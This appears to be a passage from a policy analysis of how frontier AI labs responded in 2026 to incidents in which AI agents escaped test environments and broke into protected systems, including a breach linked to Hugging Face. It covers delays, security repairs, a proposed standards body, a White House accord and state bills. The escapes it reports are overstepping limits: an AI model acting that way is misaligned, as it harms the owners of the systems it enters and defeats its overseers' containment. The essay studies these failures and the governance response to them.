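Anthropic's break-ins received much less attention than OpenAI's, but Anthropic also made expensive changes. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that it would give Anthropic time to improve its security and the alignment of its models (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

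Anthropic used part of this time to train sensitive models on isolated clusters and to fix more than 18,000 security weaknesses in its internal systems. It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work. These are repairs, although Anthropic apparently found many of the weaknesses by searching for them instead of waiting for an agent to exploit them. It also barred each new frontier model, for its first 14 days, from helping with research on its successors, except on safety. This gives staff time to study a model before it can affect the next one.

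The delay had limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company moving at that pace lost six whole weeks of progress in a year, it would still advance

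2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.77

times as far as the year before.

Amodei wanted Congress to require more than Anthropic had done voluntarily. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, he proposed that companies assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, that they undergo outside testing, and that authorities be able to block a dangerous release. This would be the most direct route to compulsory hazard analysis of frontier AI, if regulators expected companies to do more than list familiar dangers.

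Google does not appear to have disclosed a comparable break-in. It supported common standards but apparently did not slow its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. The page is a partisan attack on Amodei, so it is unreliable on Google's motives. Releasing models quickly also does not prove that Google analysed them badly.

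Much less is public about what Meta and xAI changed internally. Meta disclosed an incident but rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right" after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, but the post is not evidence that xAI changed how it builds its models.

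The severity of a company's own incident only roughly predicts its response. OpenAI had the most serious break-in and published the most detailed new requirements. But Google favoured a standards body even though it had no known break-in, and Meta had disclosed an incident but opposed such a body.

### A standards body, a White House accord and state laws

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was discussing a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the body was provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

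Li Jia reported in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that SAFA's planners wanted it to support outside tests before a model's release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and define what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part at first. A person who had worked with an earlier industry group said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution without solving the problem.

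The companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which gives it much more power than a voluntary club. SAFA would have no such law behind it. INPO, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, is a closer comparison, but its founders expected insurers to require its approval, and SAFA has no obvious equivalent to that requirement yet. SAFA could spread hazard-analysis methods as hospital accreditation did, but only if the auditors it accredits ask for a hazard analysis and not just test scores.

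The companies had first tried to set up a body with the US government. Li reports that the White House drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected to new regulation. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, instead signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask how a company looks for hazards, but the accord gives nobody the power to stop a company that does this poorly.

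By 9 September, California's legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would set standards for AI auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced OpenAI's support for both, and for bills on children's use of chatbots and on screening orders for synthetic genes. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405, as OpenAI described them, would require a particular method of hazard analysis, but they would help create a profession of outside assessors, which frontier AI lacks.

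OpenAI's position on regulation was not entirely consistent. Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules. Two weeks later the company proposed international technical standards but said it did not intend them as licensing or compulsory approval before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Under Cullen's safety case, British offshore regulators can refuse permission. Standards that give regulators no such power would be much weaker, although national governments could still add it.

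### Whether the accident caused the changes

OpenAI links much of what it did to the break-in. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone, and that it restructured its research systems afterwards. The repairs closely match the weaknesses, as Control Room matches the September failure. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would have done all this by November if its agents had stayed inside their test environment.

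The safety cases are harder to explain this way. Researchers had been proposing them for two years, and California and the European Union already expected developers to explain how they assess and reduce risks. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes an Anthropic commitment to make an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from misaligned models and explains how the company has reduced them. OpenAI published its guidelines eight days after the September escape, so it had probably started work on them earlier. That work may well have begun after July, but the idea was around long before that.

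Of these changes, the standards body is the hardest to attribute to an accident. ETV Bharat's Hindi edition reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one on 14 July, which was before the break-in became public. He wanted it to have US government backing and also used FINRA as a model. The incidents probably made Google's competitors more willing to join, and the collapse of the White House plan gave all three companies a reason to proceed alone.

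The main rival explanation is that developers made these changes because their models had become more capable. OpenAI said in August that its changes went beyond responding to the Hugging Face breach. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the California bills and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He also supported a rule that developers must promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into, which seems to be a response to the July break-in. The two explanations are hard to separate because the break-in was also evidence of what the models could do.

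Companies also have reasons to choose one explanation over the other, since it is more comfortable to tell customers and investors that their models are becoming very capable than that they lost control of a test. Anthropic announced its delay, and said that no incident had caused it, 11 days after it first sold shares to the public on 19 November. The statement may still be true, but a company's account of its own motives is weaker evidence than what it wrote or built before the accident.

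It seems most likely that the accident caused most of the specific repairs and brought forward the safety cases, while capabilities and politics were already pushing developers towards common standards. This is roughly what Kingdon's theory of policy windows predicts, since developers adopted a solution that specialists had already prepared when attention shifted. Researchers had published templates for AI safety cases in 2024, but no professional body had produced a standard way of applying STPA to frontier AI that a developer could adopt within weeks.
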